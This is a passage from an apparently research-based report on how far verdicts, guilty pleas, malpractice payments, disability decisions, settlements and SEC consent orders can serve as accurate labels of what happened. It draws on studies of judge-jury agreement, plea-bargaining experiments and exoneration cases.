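Officials can also disagree about what an exoneration means. In Illinois, exonerated people can ask a judge for a certificate of innocence, which helps them find jobs and housing, but they have to prove their innocence on the civil standard. Hinkel and Glascock (2026), in *Cook County prosecutor fights to block exonerated people from clearing their names*, report that the chief prosecutor in Chicago, Eileen O'Neill Burke, is opposing these petitions. Anyone whose petition fails is, much like Victor Nealon, cleared but without a finding of innocence.

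## Verdicts compared with a second judgment of the same case

Most crimes leave no DNA that a laboratory could retest decades later. If a jury convicts someone of assault on the word of two witnesses, nothing may ever confirm or refute the verdict. Researchers can still study such cases by asking someone else who followed the trial, usually the judge, how they would have decided. When the judge and the jury disagree about whether the defendant did it, one of them must be wrong, and researchers can count these disagreements without knowing who was right.

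### From agreement to accuracy

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006), the statistician Bruce Spencer shows how to estimate accuracy from a rate of agreement. He distinguishes verdicts that are correct in a procedural sense, meaning they are the right response to the evidence the court heard, from verdicts that are correct in an "omniscient" sense, meaning an impartial observer with complete evidence and a full understanding of the law would have reached them. The jury that convicted Alton Logan may have been right in the procedural sense, but a truth label on "Logan shot the guard" requires a verdict that is correct in the omniscient sense.

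Suppose that the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The rate of agreement, A, is therefore

A = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*² − 2*p* + 1.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 0.5 × (1 ± √(2A − 1)).

In the more recent of the two American datasets that Spencer used, judges and juries agreed in 77% of trials. If judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, each is right in either 87% or 13% of trials. The agreement rate alone can't show which, because a pair who were usually wrong would agree as often as a pair who were usually right. Spencer takes the higher figure, which seems safe. In 100 trials, both would then be right in about 75 and wrong in about 2, and they would disagree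 in 23.

A cruder estimate does not assume independence. The two disagree in 23 of 100 trials, so together they make at least 23 wrong decisions, and the less accurate one must be wrong in at least 11 or 12 of the trials.

### Shared mistakes

The formula assumes that judge and jury err independently, which is surely false. They sit through the same trial, and a witness who lies well may fool both. When that happens, they agree, and the formula treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

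For example, suppose that the evidence misleads both of them in 10 trials out of 100, and that they err independently in the other 90. To agree in 77 trials, they must agree in 67 of those 90, which means each is right in about 85% of the 90. Each would then be right in only about 76 of the 100 trials, but the formula would still give 87.

When officials conceal evidence that would have changed both the judge's and the jury's minds, the estimate of accuracy rises. A judge who believed the Fujitsu engineer would have agreed with the jury that convicted Seema Misra, and their case would have raised the estimate. Spencer therefore regards 87% as a ceiling in both senses of "correct". The ceiling must be much looser in the omniscient sense, because concealed evidence can make a verdict wrong even when the judge or jury makes no procedural mistake.

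The ceiling also assumes that judges are at least as accurate as juries. If judges were right 10 percentage points more often, 77% agreement would mean that juries were right about 82% of the time and judges about 92%. If juries were 10 points more accurate instead, the figures would swap, and 87% would be a ceiling for judges but not for juries. Spencer thinks judges are probably more accurate on average, because they know the law and sometimes see evidence that the jury doesn't.

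### Two sets of trials, half a century apart

The first large collection of such data is *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. For 3,576 criminal jury trials in the 1950s, they asked judges how they would have decided the case without a jury. The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, asked judges a similar question in 2000 and 2001. Its data cover 290 felony trials that reached a verdict in Los Angeles, Washington, D.C., the Bronx, and the Arizona county that contains Phoenix. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) compared the two datasets and found that judges and juries agreed at almost the same rate in both.

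| | 1950s | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquitted, judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicted, judge would acquit | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Total agreement | 80% | 77% |

Much of the nearly 80% agreement rate could arise by chance, because judges and juries both favour conviction in most cases. Spencer estimates that they would agree in 62% of cases in both datasets if each decided at random while keeping the same overall conviction rate. Kappa, a common measure that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.47 for the 1950s trials and 0.38 for the later ones, which statisticians usually call fair to poor. A jury that convicted everybody would have matched the judge in 82% of the later trials, more often than the real juries did.

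Judges and juries agreed much more often when the evidence was clear. In part of the 1950s data, judges also recorded whether guilt was very clear or a close question. Spencer reports that the statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair found agreement in 614 of 675 clear cases (91%) but only 307 of 516 close ones (59%). The formula converts these rates to accuracies of about 95% and 72%, or 85% across both groups. Applied to all 1,191 cases at once, it gives 87%. This estimate is too high, even if nobody lied or concealed anything, because hard cases are hard for both judge and jury, which is another reason their errors are correlated.

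A developer would want to know which verdicts came from close cases, but can't tell from the verdict alone, and the judge and jurors may disagree about whether a case was close. In the 2000–01 trials, both rated the strength of the evidence. When Spencer sorted their ratings into weak, medium and strong, the judge's and jurors' ratings matched in only 56% of trials.

None of these figures describes American courts in general. The National Center was studying hung juries (those that cannot reach a verdict), so it chose Los Angeles and Washington, which had many of them, and Phoenix, which used a procedure meant to avoid them. Other courts refused to take part. The center sampled cases at different rates in the four places and did not report the rates, so nobody can reweight the results. The judges were also answering a questionnaire, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to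 prison.

### Estimating each kind of error

The formula gives one accuracy figure for all verdicts, so Spencer used the ratings of the evidence to separate false convictions from false acquittals. Two verdicts and two three-level ratings can combine in 36 ways, and 271 of the trials had all four pieces of information. He assumed that each defendant belongs to one of two hidden groups, "guilty" and "not guilty", and that verdicts and ratings depend partly on the group. He then estimated the group sizes and error rates that best reproduce the number of trials with each combination. Medical researchers use similar models to evaluate two diagnostic tests when there is no perfect test to compare them with.

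In every 100 of these trials, the preferred version of the model puts the number of innocent defendants at about 28 and the number of guilty ones at 72. Juries convicted 7 of the 28 and acquitted 10 of the 72. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, sets the juries' results beside those of the judges:

| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 83% | 88% |
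| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Convictions that were wrong | 10% | 13% |
| Acquittals that were wrong | 32% | 7% |

A quarter of innocent defendants were convicted, but they made up only a tenth of all convictions because most defendants were guilty. A developer starts from the verdict, so the relevant error rates are 10% for "guilty" labels and 32% for "not guilty" labels. On these estimates, using the juries' verdicts would have been right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for labelling all 271 defendants guilty.

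The estimates are imprecise and sensitive to the choice of trials and model. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, is 7 percentage points for the 25% and 9 points for the 32%. Without the five trials in which the jury rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway, the estimated share of innocent defendants convicted falls from 25% to 17%. A simpler version of the model, which Spencer rejected because it fitted the data less well, put that share at 6% and the share of wrong convictions at 1%. Gastwirth and Sinclair, who used a different model on burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, estimated that juries convicted fewer than 1% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of about 9 points.

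The model's hidden groups also may not match actual guilt and innocence. The model infers them from patterns of agreement, and judges and juries are supposed to agree on an acquittal when the evidence is thin, whether or not the defendant committed the crime. The "not guilty" group therefore probably includes both innocent people and guilty people whose guilt the prosecution could not prove. Some of the 10% of convictions counted as wrong may be convictions of people who committed the crime. Mistakes shared by judge and jury lower the estimate, because the model cannot detect a wrongful conviction that both supported.

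Even so, the 10% figure exceeds the 9% limit for a calibrated jury with a threshold of 91%. If the estimate is roughly right, either these juries convicted with less confidence than judges think the standard requires, or they were overconfident. Spencer says that the estimates are "no basis for action other than future studies". Further research on these trials is impossible because the promises of confidentiality that persuaded people to take part prevent anyone from checking which verdicts an appeal or a DNA test later overturned.

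### Were the acquitted innocent?

In the 2000–01 trials, judges would have convicted 58% of the people whom juries acquitted. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes juries as overwhelmingly the more lenient side when the two disagree. This doesn't establish that juries let guilty people go and that judges know better. Kalven and Zeisel offered a version of that view that is kinder to juries. Their "liberation hypothesis" was that when the evidence is too close to settle the verdict, jurors feel free to follow their sympathies.

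Daniel Givelber and Amy Farrell tested this on the later trials in their book *Not Guilty: Are the Acquitted Innocent?* (2012). According to a review by the law professor Darryl Brown (2013), they knew which cases the jurors themselves found close, which Kalven and Zeisel did not. Judges and jurors found different cases close. Juries acquitted more often in the cases they found close, but jurors' answers about the fairness of the law or their trust in the police mattered least in those cases. They seem to have treated uncertainty as a reason to acquit, as the law requires. Jurors' sympathies mattered more in cases that judges thought clear.

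Givelber and Farrell concede that they cannot estimate how many of the acquitted were innocent, but they offer some hints. Defendants who had refused a plea bargain because they insisted they were innocent were acquitted in 44% of their trials, more often than other defendants. Those who testified and brought at least one other witness were also acquitted more often. We would expect this if juries were picking out innocent people, but Brown notes other explanations. Someone who insists on innocence may push a lawyer to work harder, or may know that the prosecution's case is weak.

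Their better argument is that nobody has shown that judges are right when a judge and jury disagree. Judges spend their careers watching defendants who are mostly guilty, and may come to expect guilt. When judges decide cases without a jury, they acquit at least as often as juries do, which suggests that they may be harsher on a questionnaire than in court. That comparison is only suggestive, because defendants can often give up a jury and may do so when they expect a sympathetic judge.

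The results by race are harder to explain away. Juries acquitted 29% of black defendants and 32% of others, while judges would have acquitted 14% and 26%. If the judges were right, prosecutors must have been bringing stronger cases against black defendants than against others, which Givelber and Farrell think unlikely given the other evidence on how prosecutors treat race. These data can't settle whether the judges were right. If they were wrong, verdicts by judges sitting alone might contain systematic label noise that jury verdicts largely avoid.

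All this affects Spencer's 32% estimate. His model does not rely on the judge being right, and he estimates that judges would convict more innocent people than juries do. But in about 18 of every 100 trials, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, and he estimates that the judge was right in roughly half of these. A developer who accepts the 32% estimate should treat an acquittal as modest evidence of innocence, correct perhaps two times in three, and should treat even that figure as rough.

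### Doctors' opinions on malpractice claims

A judge who watches a trial shares most of the jury's sources of error, while a specialist who reads the file afterwards shares fewer. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. The files held medical records, sworn testimony, internal investigations and expert opinions from both sides, according to CRICO, Harvard's hospital insurer, which took part in the study and helped pay for it.

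A reviewer spent 1.6 hours on each file, on average. If the patient had suffered an injury, the reviewer judged on a six-point scale whether a medical error had caused it, and any score that meant "more likely than not" counted as an error. For 1,441 claims, the reviewers reached a view on whether there had been an injury and an error:

| | Injury caused by error | Injury, but no error | No injury |
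|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 653 | 145 | 6 |
| Not paid | 236 | 370 | 31 |

Studdert and colleagues emphasise that 73% of claims with an error led to payment and 72% of claims without one did not. They conclude that the system does a reasonable job of telling good claims from bad. To judge payment as a label for error, however, we need to know how many paid and unpaid claims involved an error. Of the 804 paid claims, 151 involved no error, so "paid" would be wrong 19% of the time as a label for "a medical error injured this patient". Of the 637 unpaid claims, 236 did involve an error, so "not paid" would be wrong 37% of the time as a label for "no medical error injured this patient".

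Most of these outcomes were settlements, in which the insurer usually pays without admitting anything, but verdicts did not match the reviewers' opinion more often. The outcome matched in 70% of the claims that went to a verdict and 73% of those that settled or otherwise ended out of court. Of the 208 claims that went to a verdict, 50 ended in payment, and the reviewers found no error in 11 of those (22%). The other 158 ended without payment, and the reviewers found an error in 52 of them (33%). The claims that went to a verdict may have been harder, so this doesn't show that juries are worse than insurers at spotting errors. But keeping only the verdicts would not have given a developer cleaner labels.

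The reviewers' opinions can also be wrong. They could see how each claim had ended because the outcome could not be removed from the files. They were told to ignore it, but people find that hard, and a doctor who knows that an insurer paid half a million dollars may be more likely to see a mistake. This would make payment look like a better guide to error than it is. Ordinary disagreement among doctors has the opposite effect, because some of the apparent mistakes in payment must really be mistakes by the reviewers. When a second reviewer read 148 of the files without knowing the first opinion, kappa for the judgment of error was 0.63. It was 0.80 for surgery and only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses.

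Insurers or courts paid 19% of the claims in which the reviewer saw little or no evidence of error. The share rose steadily with the reviewer's confidence, reaching 84% where the reviewer was virtually certain of an error. Doubtful medical judgments can hardly explain why the other 16% of patients in that most certain group got nothing. The average payment was about $522,000 when there had been an error and $313,000 when there had not, so a small payment is weaker evidence of a mistake than a large one.

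Part of the mismatch arises because the reviewers and the courts judged different things. The reviewers looked for error, meaning a plan that was carried out wrongly or was wrong to begin with, whereas courts decide whether the doctor was negligent. Error and negligence are similar, but a surgeon can make an error that a careful surgeon might also have made. A jury would be right to find no negligence in such a case, but it would be false to label the case "the surgeon made no error" on the basis of that verdict.

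Insurers paid 28% of the claims without an error in Studdert and colleagues' sample of 1,452. Studdert and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frederick Cheney and others of about 1,000 anaesthesia claims, in which insurers paid 42% of the claims where care had been adequate. Across the earlier research, the share of such claims that were paid ranges from 16% to 59%. Teaching hospitals and severe injuries were also over-represented among the 1,452 claims, so 19% and 37% are better read as rough magnitudes than as rates to use in a training program.

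### Disability benefits

Regulators and benefit agencies issue far more findings than courts do, but few researchers have checked their accuracy. The best-known attempt is *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, 2004), which examined the US Social Security Administration's decisions about whether applicants were too disabled to work. The study used a long-running survey of older Americans and focused on those who had applied for benefits between 1992 and 1996. It compared the agency's final decision, after any appeals, with what the applicants told the survey about their own ability to work.

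Their model treats both as noisy indicators of a person's true condition, with errors that balance out on average. They estimated that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60% of those the agency turned down were disabled. If the second figure is right, a developer who labelled "this person is unable to work" as false whenever the agency rejected a claim would be wrong more often than right.

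The 60% figure depends on whether the applicants' answers were unbiased. The survey did not affect anyone's benefits, so applicants had nothing to gain by lying. But someone who has stopped working and lost an appeal may sincerely come to believe that work was impossible, which would inflate the figure. Applicants may also apply a looser test of disability than the law does, in which case some of the rejections were correct under the agency's rules.

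More recently, Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, matched survey answers to administrative records and also found that false rejections were widespread. Among people whose disability prevented work, women were 12.8 percentage points more likely than men to be rejected, after allowing for health conditions, occupation and demographic differences. The gap arose because assessors judged that women had more remaining capacity to work. A model trained on these decisions could learn to rate a woman as fitter for work than a man with the same back injury.

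In the jury trials, malpractice claims and disability cases, findings against the side that had to prove its case were wrong about two or three times as often as findings in its favour. The burden of proof explains part of this, since a prosecutor, patient or applicant who is right but short of evidence loses. The mix of cases explains another part, because most of the defendants were probably guilty and most of the malpractice claims did involve an error, so there were more true claims to reject by mistake than false ones to accept. In a court where most claims were groundless, findings in favour of the side with the burden of proof could be the less reliable ones.

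### Placebo trials

Every design so far compares one fallible opinion with another. In *Placebo Trials*, Hayley Stillwell (2025) proposes staging trials in which the correct verdict is known in advance. A court would summon and select jurors as usual, lawyers would present a case before a judge, and the jury would deliberate and return a verdict. Only the jurors would believe the trial was real. The defendant would have committed no crime, and the prosecution would always fail to prove some element of the charge, so any conviction would be a mistake.

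Stillwell wants to use such trials mainly as experiments. Two groups of juries would see the same trial with one difference, such as evidence that the defendant belonged to a gang, and a researcher would compare how often they acquitted. Researchers could also test the effect of a cash bonus for a correct verdict, an early instruction on the presumption of innocence, or a rule that lets juries convict without being unanimous. Mock juries can test the same things more cheaply, but mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and many such studies count individual votes without requiring the group to reach a verdict. Interviews with real jurors are reliable only if the jurors are honest and know their own motives. Stillwell also argues that the laws protecting the secrecy of deliberations would not apply to the experimental trials, so researchers could listen in.

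Many juries could decide exactly the same placebo trial, which is its most useful feature for assessing verdicts as labels. A real trial happens once, so nobody knows whether another jury would have reached the same verdict. Repeating a placebo trial with different juries would show how much the verdict depends on the evidence and how much on who is on the jury.

Researchers could also use placebo trials to measure how far shared difficulty distorts Spencer's formula. Suppose 10% of juries wrongly convict in one placebo trial and 50% do so in a harder one, so that juries are right 70% of the time overall. Two juries that see the same trial would agree 82% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, or 66% on average. From that agreement rate, the formula would give an accuracy of 78%, which is eight points too high. Nobody can calculate this error for real trials, because the correct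 verdicts are unknown.

Placebo trials face large practical obstacles. Stillwell expects that testing a single variable would take hundreds of trials, each costing about as much as a real one. Jurors might well resent spending days on a fake trial, and jurors in real trials might start to wonder whether the defendant was an actor. Stillwell suggests asking jurors in advance to consent to the possibility of a placebo trial, and telling them that the right verdict could go either way, although it would always be an acquittal. Telling them this would be another deception, and it would stop working once people read about it.

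The claim that acquittal is objectively correct is also disputable. If the prosecution offers no evidence on some element, an American judge should normally acquit without sending the case to the jury, so a realistic placebo trial needs a case strong enough to reach the jurors but too weak to justify a conviction. Lawyers could disagree about whether a given script meets that description. The defendant is certainly innocent, so placebo trials are a firm test of false convictions in the omniscient sense. But they contain no guilty defendants, so they cannot measure false acquittals, and the error rate they produce would depend on how misleading the script was. They would also miss errors that don't originate with the jury, such as those caused by a police officer hiding a file, unless the researchers wrote them into the script.

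## Guilty pleas, settlements and regulatory orders

Most official outcomes come from agreements rather than trials. Dervan, Edkins and Johnson report in *Victims of Coercive Plea Bargaining* (2023) that guilty pleas produce almost 98% of convictions in American federal courts and 94% in state courts. The state figure is for people sentenced in 2006, but it is close to the 95% that Gross and colleagues gave for felonies in 2014. Most civil claims and regulatory cases that don't fail early also end in a deal. A developer who collected legal findings in bulk would therefore get mostly the results of negotiations, in which each side accepted terms it preferred to the risk of a trial.

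### Why an innocent person might plead guilty

In a plea bargain, the prosecutor offers to drop or reduce a charge, or to recommend a lighter sentence, if the defendant gives up the right to a trial. (About a quarter of federal guilty pleas involve no such agreement.) A judge then checks that the plea is voluntary and has some factual basis. The check for a factual basis can be minimal. Wilford, Gonzales and Khairalla (2024) note in *When pleas precede evidence* that a court may rely on the police report alone, or even on the plea itself.

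The discount for pleading guilty is large. Dervan and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study in which people convicted at trial received sentences 57% longer than people who pleaded guilty, and a federal study that found a 64% difference. These figures equal discounts of 36% and 39%. Adults interviewed in New York received sentences that were on average 80% shorter than those they expected after a trial, but some may have expected the harshest possible sentence.

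Suppose prosecutors charge a man with a burglary he did not commit. He faces five years in prison if a jury convicts him, and his lawyer puts the chance of that at 30%. The prosecutor offers him one year. Let S be the sentence on offer, T the sentence after a trial and *q* the chance of conviction. If he wants to spend as little time in prison as possible on average, he should plead guilty when

S < *q* × T.

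Here *q* × T is 1.5 years, so pleading guilty saves him six months on average. A guilty man with an 80% chance of conviction faces an average of four years and should also accept. If the prosecutor had offered both men two years, the guilty one would have accepted and the innocent one would have refused. A large discount therefore makes a guilty plea weaker evidence of guilt. Wilford and colleagues point out that prosecutors have the most reason to offer large discounts when their evidence is weak, which is when the defendant is most likely to be innocent.

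The choice is harder still for someone who cannot afford bail. If the trial is eight months away and the prosecutor offers immediate release in return for a plea, the defendant will spend less time in jail by pleading guilty, even if acquittal is certain. The formula leaves out the lasting harm of a criminal record, but that may seem remote to someone who is about to lose a job or a home. In a study of 76,000 arrests in Delaware, which Dervan and colleagues also cite, pretrial detention raised the likelihood of a guilty plea by 46%.

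In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court expected competent lawyers to prevent false pleas. But almost 45% of the defence lawyers in a nine-state survey admitted advising clients they believed innocent to accept a favourable deal. *Understanding Attorneys’ Plea Advice* reports an experiment in which 62% of lawyers recommended the plea when the client was guilty and 23% when the client was innocent.

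Defence lawyers may also have little information about a case. In the Arizona county that contains Phoenix, special courts handle some cases soon after arrest. According to Wilford and colleagues, the defence typically receives a police report, the client's criminal record and a plea offer, with a warning that any later offer will be substantially harsher.

### Students accused of cheating

In early experiments, participants imagined facing a criminal charge. In one from the 1970s, 18% of students who imagined being innocent chose to plead guilty, compared with 83% of those who imagined being guilty. What people say they would do does not reliably predict what they do under pressure, so later researchers made students believe they were really in trouble.

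Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins published the best-known of these studies in 2013. Students at a small American university solved logic problems, first with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and then alone. In half the sessions, the partner asked for help with the individual problems, and nearly every student gave it, which broke the rules. In the other half, the partner stayed silent. A research assistant who did not know which students had broken the rules then accused every student of cheating, saying that the student's and partner's papers shared wrong answers that were very unlikely to match by chance.

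Each student could admit to cheating and lose the course credit promised for taking part, or go before a review board. The assistant said the board found 80–90% of students guilty, and that those students lost the credit and also had to take ethics training. Of the 37 guilty students, 33 took the deal (89%), as did 22 of the 39 innocent ones (56%). Innocent students took it more often when the ethics training was a semester-long course (61%) than when it was nine hours of seminars (52%), but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

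These students had no adviser. Henderson and Levett (2018), in *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas*, used a similar set-up with 199 students in Florida. Most of them spoke by phone to someone they took for a university advocate. Overall, 71% of guilty students and 37% of innocent ones accepted the punishment on offer, but the rates depended heavily on the advocate's advice:

| Advocate's advice | Innocent students who pleaded guilty | Guilty students who pleaded guilty |
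|---|---|---|
| Go to the hearing | 4% | 64% |
| Neutral account of both options | 47% | 55% |
| Accept the punishment | 58% | 91% |

A plea was strong evidence of guilt when the advocate advised against it, and almost no evidence when the advocate stayed neutral. Each group had only about 25 students, so the 4% is probably one person. If real defendants behave at all similarly, though, a plea's value as a label depends on a private conversation that no court record contains.

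*Bargained Justice*, by Pardieck, Edkins and Dervan, reports similar results from experiments in the United States, Japan and South Korea. In all three countries, a substantial number of innocent participants pleaded guilty, and some also gave false evidence against another person to get a better deal.

The same thing happened in a real murder case. In 1979 someone raped and killed Eva Gail Patterson in Hattiesburg, Mississippi. Under threat of the death penalty, Bobby Ray Dixon and Phillip Bivens pleaded guilty and testified against Larry Ruffin, whom a jury convicted. Dervan and colleagues recount that DNA tests in 2010 excluded all three men and identified a fourth. A dataset would have contained two guilty pleas and a verdict from a contested trial that agreed with one another but were wrong.

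The laboratory rates could overstate or understate how often real defendants plead guilty falsely. An ethics course is far less frightening than prison, but losing course credit is also far less serious than a criminal conviction. The experiments are better evidence against the Supreme Court's statement in *Menna v. New York* (1975) that a voluntary plea, made with a lawyer's advice, is a highly reliable admission of guilt.

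### How much a plea adds to the evidence

In the 2013 experiment, 22 of the 55 students who pleaded guilty were innocent, or 40%. The figure is so high partly because half of all the students were innocent. To work out the reliability of pleas elsewhere, we need to know how many defendants are guilty before anyone makes an offer. Let *g* be that share, *a* the share of guilty defendants who accept, and *b* the share of innocent defendants who accept. The chance that someone who pleads guilty really is guilty is then

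*g* × *a* / (*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*).

Wilford and colleagues took *a* and *b* from an online simulation with more than 1,100 participants, in which 47.9% of the guilty and 13.7% of the innocent accepted. If 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, about 383 guilty people and 27 innocent ones will plead guilty, so 93% of the pleas will be true. Putting the rates from all three experiments into the formula gives the following results:

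| Rates taken from | True pleas if 50% of defendants are guilty | If 80% are guilty | If 95% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilford and colleagues | 78% | 93% | 99% |
| Henderson and Levett | 66% | 88% | 97% |
| Dervan and Edkins's 2013 experiment | 61% | 86% | 97% |

The reliability of a guilty plea depends mostly on the evidence that existed before it. Where police and prosecutors bring only strong cases, nearly all guilty pleas will be true, because nearly all defendants are guilty whether or not they plead guilty. Where they charge people on thin evidence, a plea makes guilt more likely, but many of the labels will still be false.

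Wilford and colleagues suggest a starting assumption that 50% of defendants offered a plea soon after arrest are guilty, rising to 80% for offers shortly before trial. This would make 22% of early pleas false. However, they count a defendant as guilty only if the state could prove it, as the presumption of innocence requires. Some people whom prosecutors could never convict did commit the crime, so the share of early pleas that come from innocent people should be lower than 22%.

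Direct evidence on real pleas is scarce. Dervan and colleagues report that 15% of the first 1,700 people in the National Registry of Exonerations had pleaded guilty, as had 48 of the 161 people it added in 2021. These shares don't give an error rate, because a false plea is especially hard to undo. The sentence is often over before anyone investigates, the defendant may have signed away the right to appeal, and there is no trial record to check for mistakes. In England, John Baldwin and Michael McConville judged about 2% of guilty pleas to be of doubtful validity. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes coercive plea bargaining, quotes Dervan as estimating from the literature that false pleas make up between 1.6% and 8% of all convictions, a range so wide that it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

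### The Harris County drug cases

The false drug convictions in Houston came to light because the laboratory for Harris County, Texas, tested samples even after defendants had pleaded guilty. Police there made arrests based on cheap roadside kits, in which a chemical changes colour when it touches a drug. Some legal substances produce the same colour.

In August 2010, Houston officers found a white crumb on the floor of Amy Albritton's car, and a drug test kit indicated cocaine. Albritton insisted that she had no drugs. She faced up to two years in jail and pleaded guilty in exchange for a 45-day sentence. Early the next year, the laboratory found no illegal drug in the crumb, but Albritton did not learn this until years later, after she had lost a job and a home because of the conviction.

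The county's prosecutors eventually reviewed such cases. The National Registry of Exonerations counted 71 people cleared of drug crimes in the county between the start of 2014 and late 2015, all of whom had pleaded guilty. By the end of 2016, the total over four years was nearly 200. Many had faced months in jail waiting for a trial and years more if they lost, while the plea offer would send them home quickly.

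Some of these defendants probably believed that they had bought real drugs, so their pleas would have been honest but untrue. Neither a defendant nor the judge who accepts the plea can tell what a powder is by looking at it. A developer should therefore label the statement "the powder was cocaine" using the laboratory report and ignore the plea.

### Convictions without an admission

Some defendants plead guilty while insisting that they are innocent. Lawyers call this an *Alford* plea, after *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970). Henry Alford, who was charged with murder, pleaded guilty to a lesser degree of murder but told the judge that he had not shot anyone and was pleading guilty to avoid the death penalty. The Supreme Court held that a judge may accept such a plea if there is strong evidence of guilt. A few states, including Indiana and New Jersey, do not allow it.

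David Vasquez made an *Alford* plea in Virginia after the 1984 rape and murder of Carolyn Jean Hamm. Dervan and colleagues describe how police fed details of the crime to Vasquez, whose IQ was below 70, until he repeated them. Semen from the scene did not match his blood type, so prosecutors supposed he had an accomplice. They offered to drop the death penalty, and he accepted on his lawyer's advice. Three years later, a similar murder led police to Timothy Spencer, whom DNA linked to a series of killings. The governor pardoned Vasquez in 1989.

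A no-contest plea neither admits nor denies the charge. It appeals to defendants who expect the injured person to sue, because courts generally don't accept the plea as evidence in later cases. Courts punish these defendants just as they punish those who admit guilt, so a dataset that records only "convicted" has the same label for defendants who denied the charge, refused to answer it or fully confessed.

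An ordinary guilty plea can also be to the wrong offence. In Missouri, drivers charged with speeding have often pleaded guilty to driving with defective equipment, which adds no points to their licences. Nobody involved thinks the car was faulty. Some of the sub-postmasters' pleas to false accounting also came from bargains over the charge. The offence named in a plea is a term of the bargain, so a developer can't assume it describes what happened.

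### Settlements

In a civil settlement, the defendant usually pays the claimant to drop the case and admits nothing. Suppose a claimant demands $100,000 for an injury. A trial would cost the defendant $50,000 in legal fees and the claimant $30,000, and each side pays its own costs, as is normal in the United States.

If the claim is weak, with a 20% chance of success, the defendant can expect a trial to cost $20,000 in damages and $50,000 in fees. Settling for anything less than $70,000 is cheaper, as long as the claimant seems willing to go to trial. If the claim is strong, with an 80% chance of success, the claimant can expect a trial to yield $80,000 less $30,000 in fees, and should accept anything above $50,000. A $60,000 settlement makes sense in both cases, so someone who sees only the payment cannot tell whether the claim was weak or strong.

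Settlements also depend on pressures unrelated to who was at fault. A claimant with medical bills may be unable to wait two years for a larger sum. If the driver who hit a cyclist has $25,000 of insurance and no savings, the cyclist may settle for $25,000 however strong the claim is. A company may pay a groundless claim to keep its internal emails out of court, or refuse to pay good claims for fear of encouraging more.

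American courts generally refuse to treat settlements as evidence of fault. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars both sides from using a settlement, an offer to settle or statements made in negotiations to prove or disprove a disputed claim. If a bus company pays one passenger after a crash, another passenger generally can't cite that payment to show the driver was careless. A court may admit the settlement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness has been paid and may be biased.

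The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that people would be less willing to settle if their offers could be used against them, which does not affect the labelling of past events. The second is relevant to labels, because a party may offer to settle when it wants to end the dispute, even if it does not believe the claim is valid. The committee added that this explanation is less convincing when the offer is close to the full value of the claim. Payments can carry some information, as the malpractice claims showed, but a developer would need to know the sum paid, the size of the claim and the likely legal costs. Settlement agreements often keep the sum secret.

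### Consent orders and the SEC

A regulator that suspects wrongdoing can try to prove its case before a court or an agency judge, or it can negotiate a consent order. The resulting documents may look very similar. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, issues many settled orders in which it "finds" that a company misled investors. These orders usually state that the company neither admits nor denies the findings, with a footnote saying that the findings are not binding on anyone else in any other proceeding. A program that searched for "finds" would collect these orders as if someone neutral had tested the evidence. Researchers have built fraud-detection models on SEC releases.

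The best-known challenge to this practice came from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors in a $1 billion fund of mortgage-linked assets by not telling them that the bank had helped choose the assets and then bet against them. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Rakoff refused to approve the deal, saying he could not judge whether it was fair or served the public when nobody had proved or admitted any of the facts.

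In June 2014 a federal appeal court ruled that Rakoff had asked for too much. It said a judge should check that a consent decree is lawful, clear and free of collusion, but may not require the SEC to establish the truth of its allegations. The court wrote: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." Rakoff approved the settlement that August. For labelling, the ruling supports his original objection, because it confirms that a judge can approve a decree without anyone having established what happened.

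In July 2012 a jury found Brian Stoker, a Citigroup manager who had worked on the deal, not liable. The verdict concerned Stoker's own conduct, so it did not clear the bank. But it shows that an accusation can lead one party to pay a large sum and still fail when another party contests it.

From 1972 until 2026, the SEC also barred settling defendants from publicly denying its allegations. They could still deny them in other legal proceedings, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* explains. After the Citigroup dispute, the SEC began to demand admissions in some cases. Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* (2026) lists the criteria, which included conduct that posed a significant risk to investors. Most companies still settled without admitting anything.

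On May 18, 2026, the SEC ended its ban on public denials by defendants who settle. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026), the agency will not enforce the ban in old settlements either, and it can still settle with or without an admission. A company may now pay a penalty and announce the same day that it did nothing wrong and settled only to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

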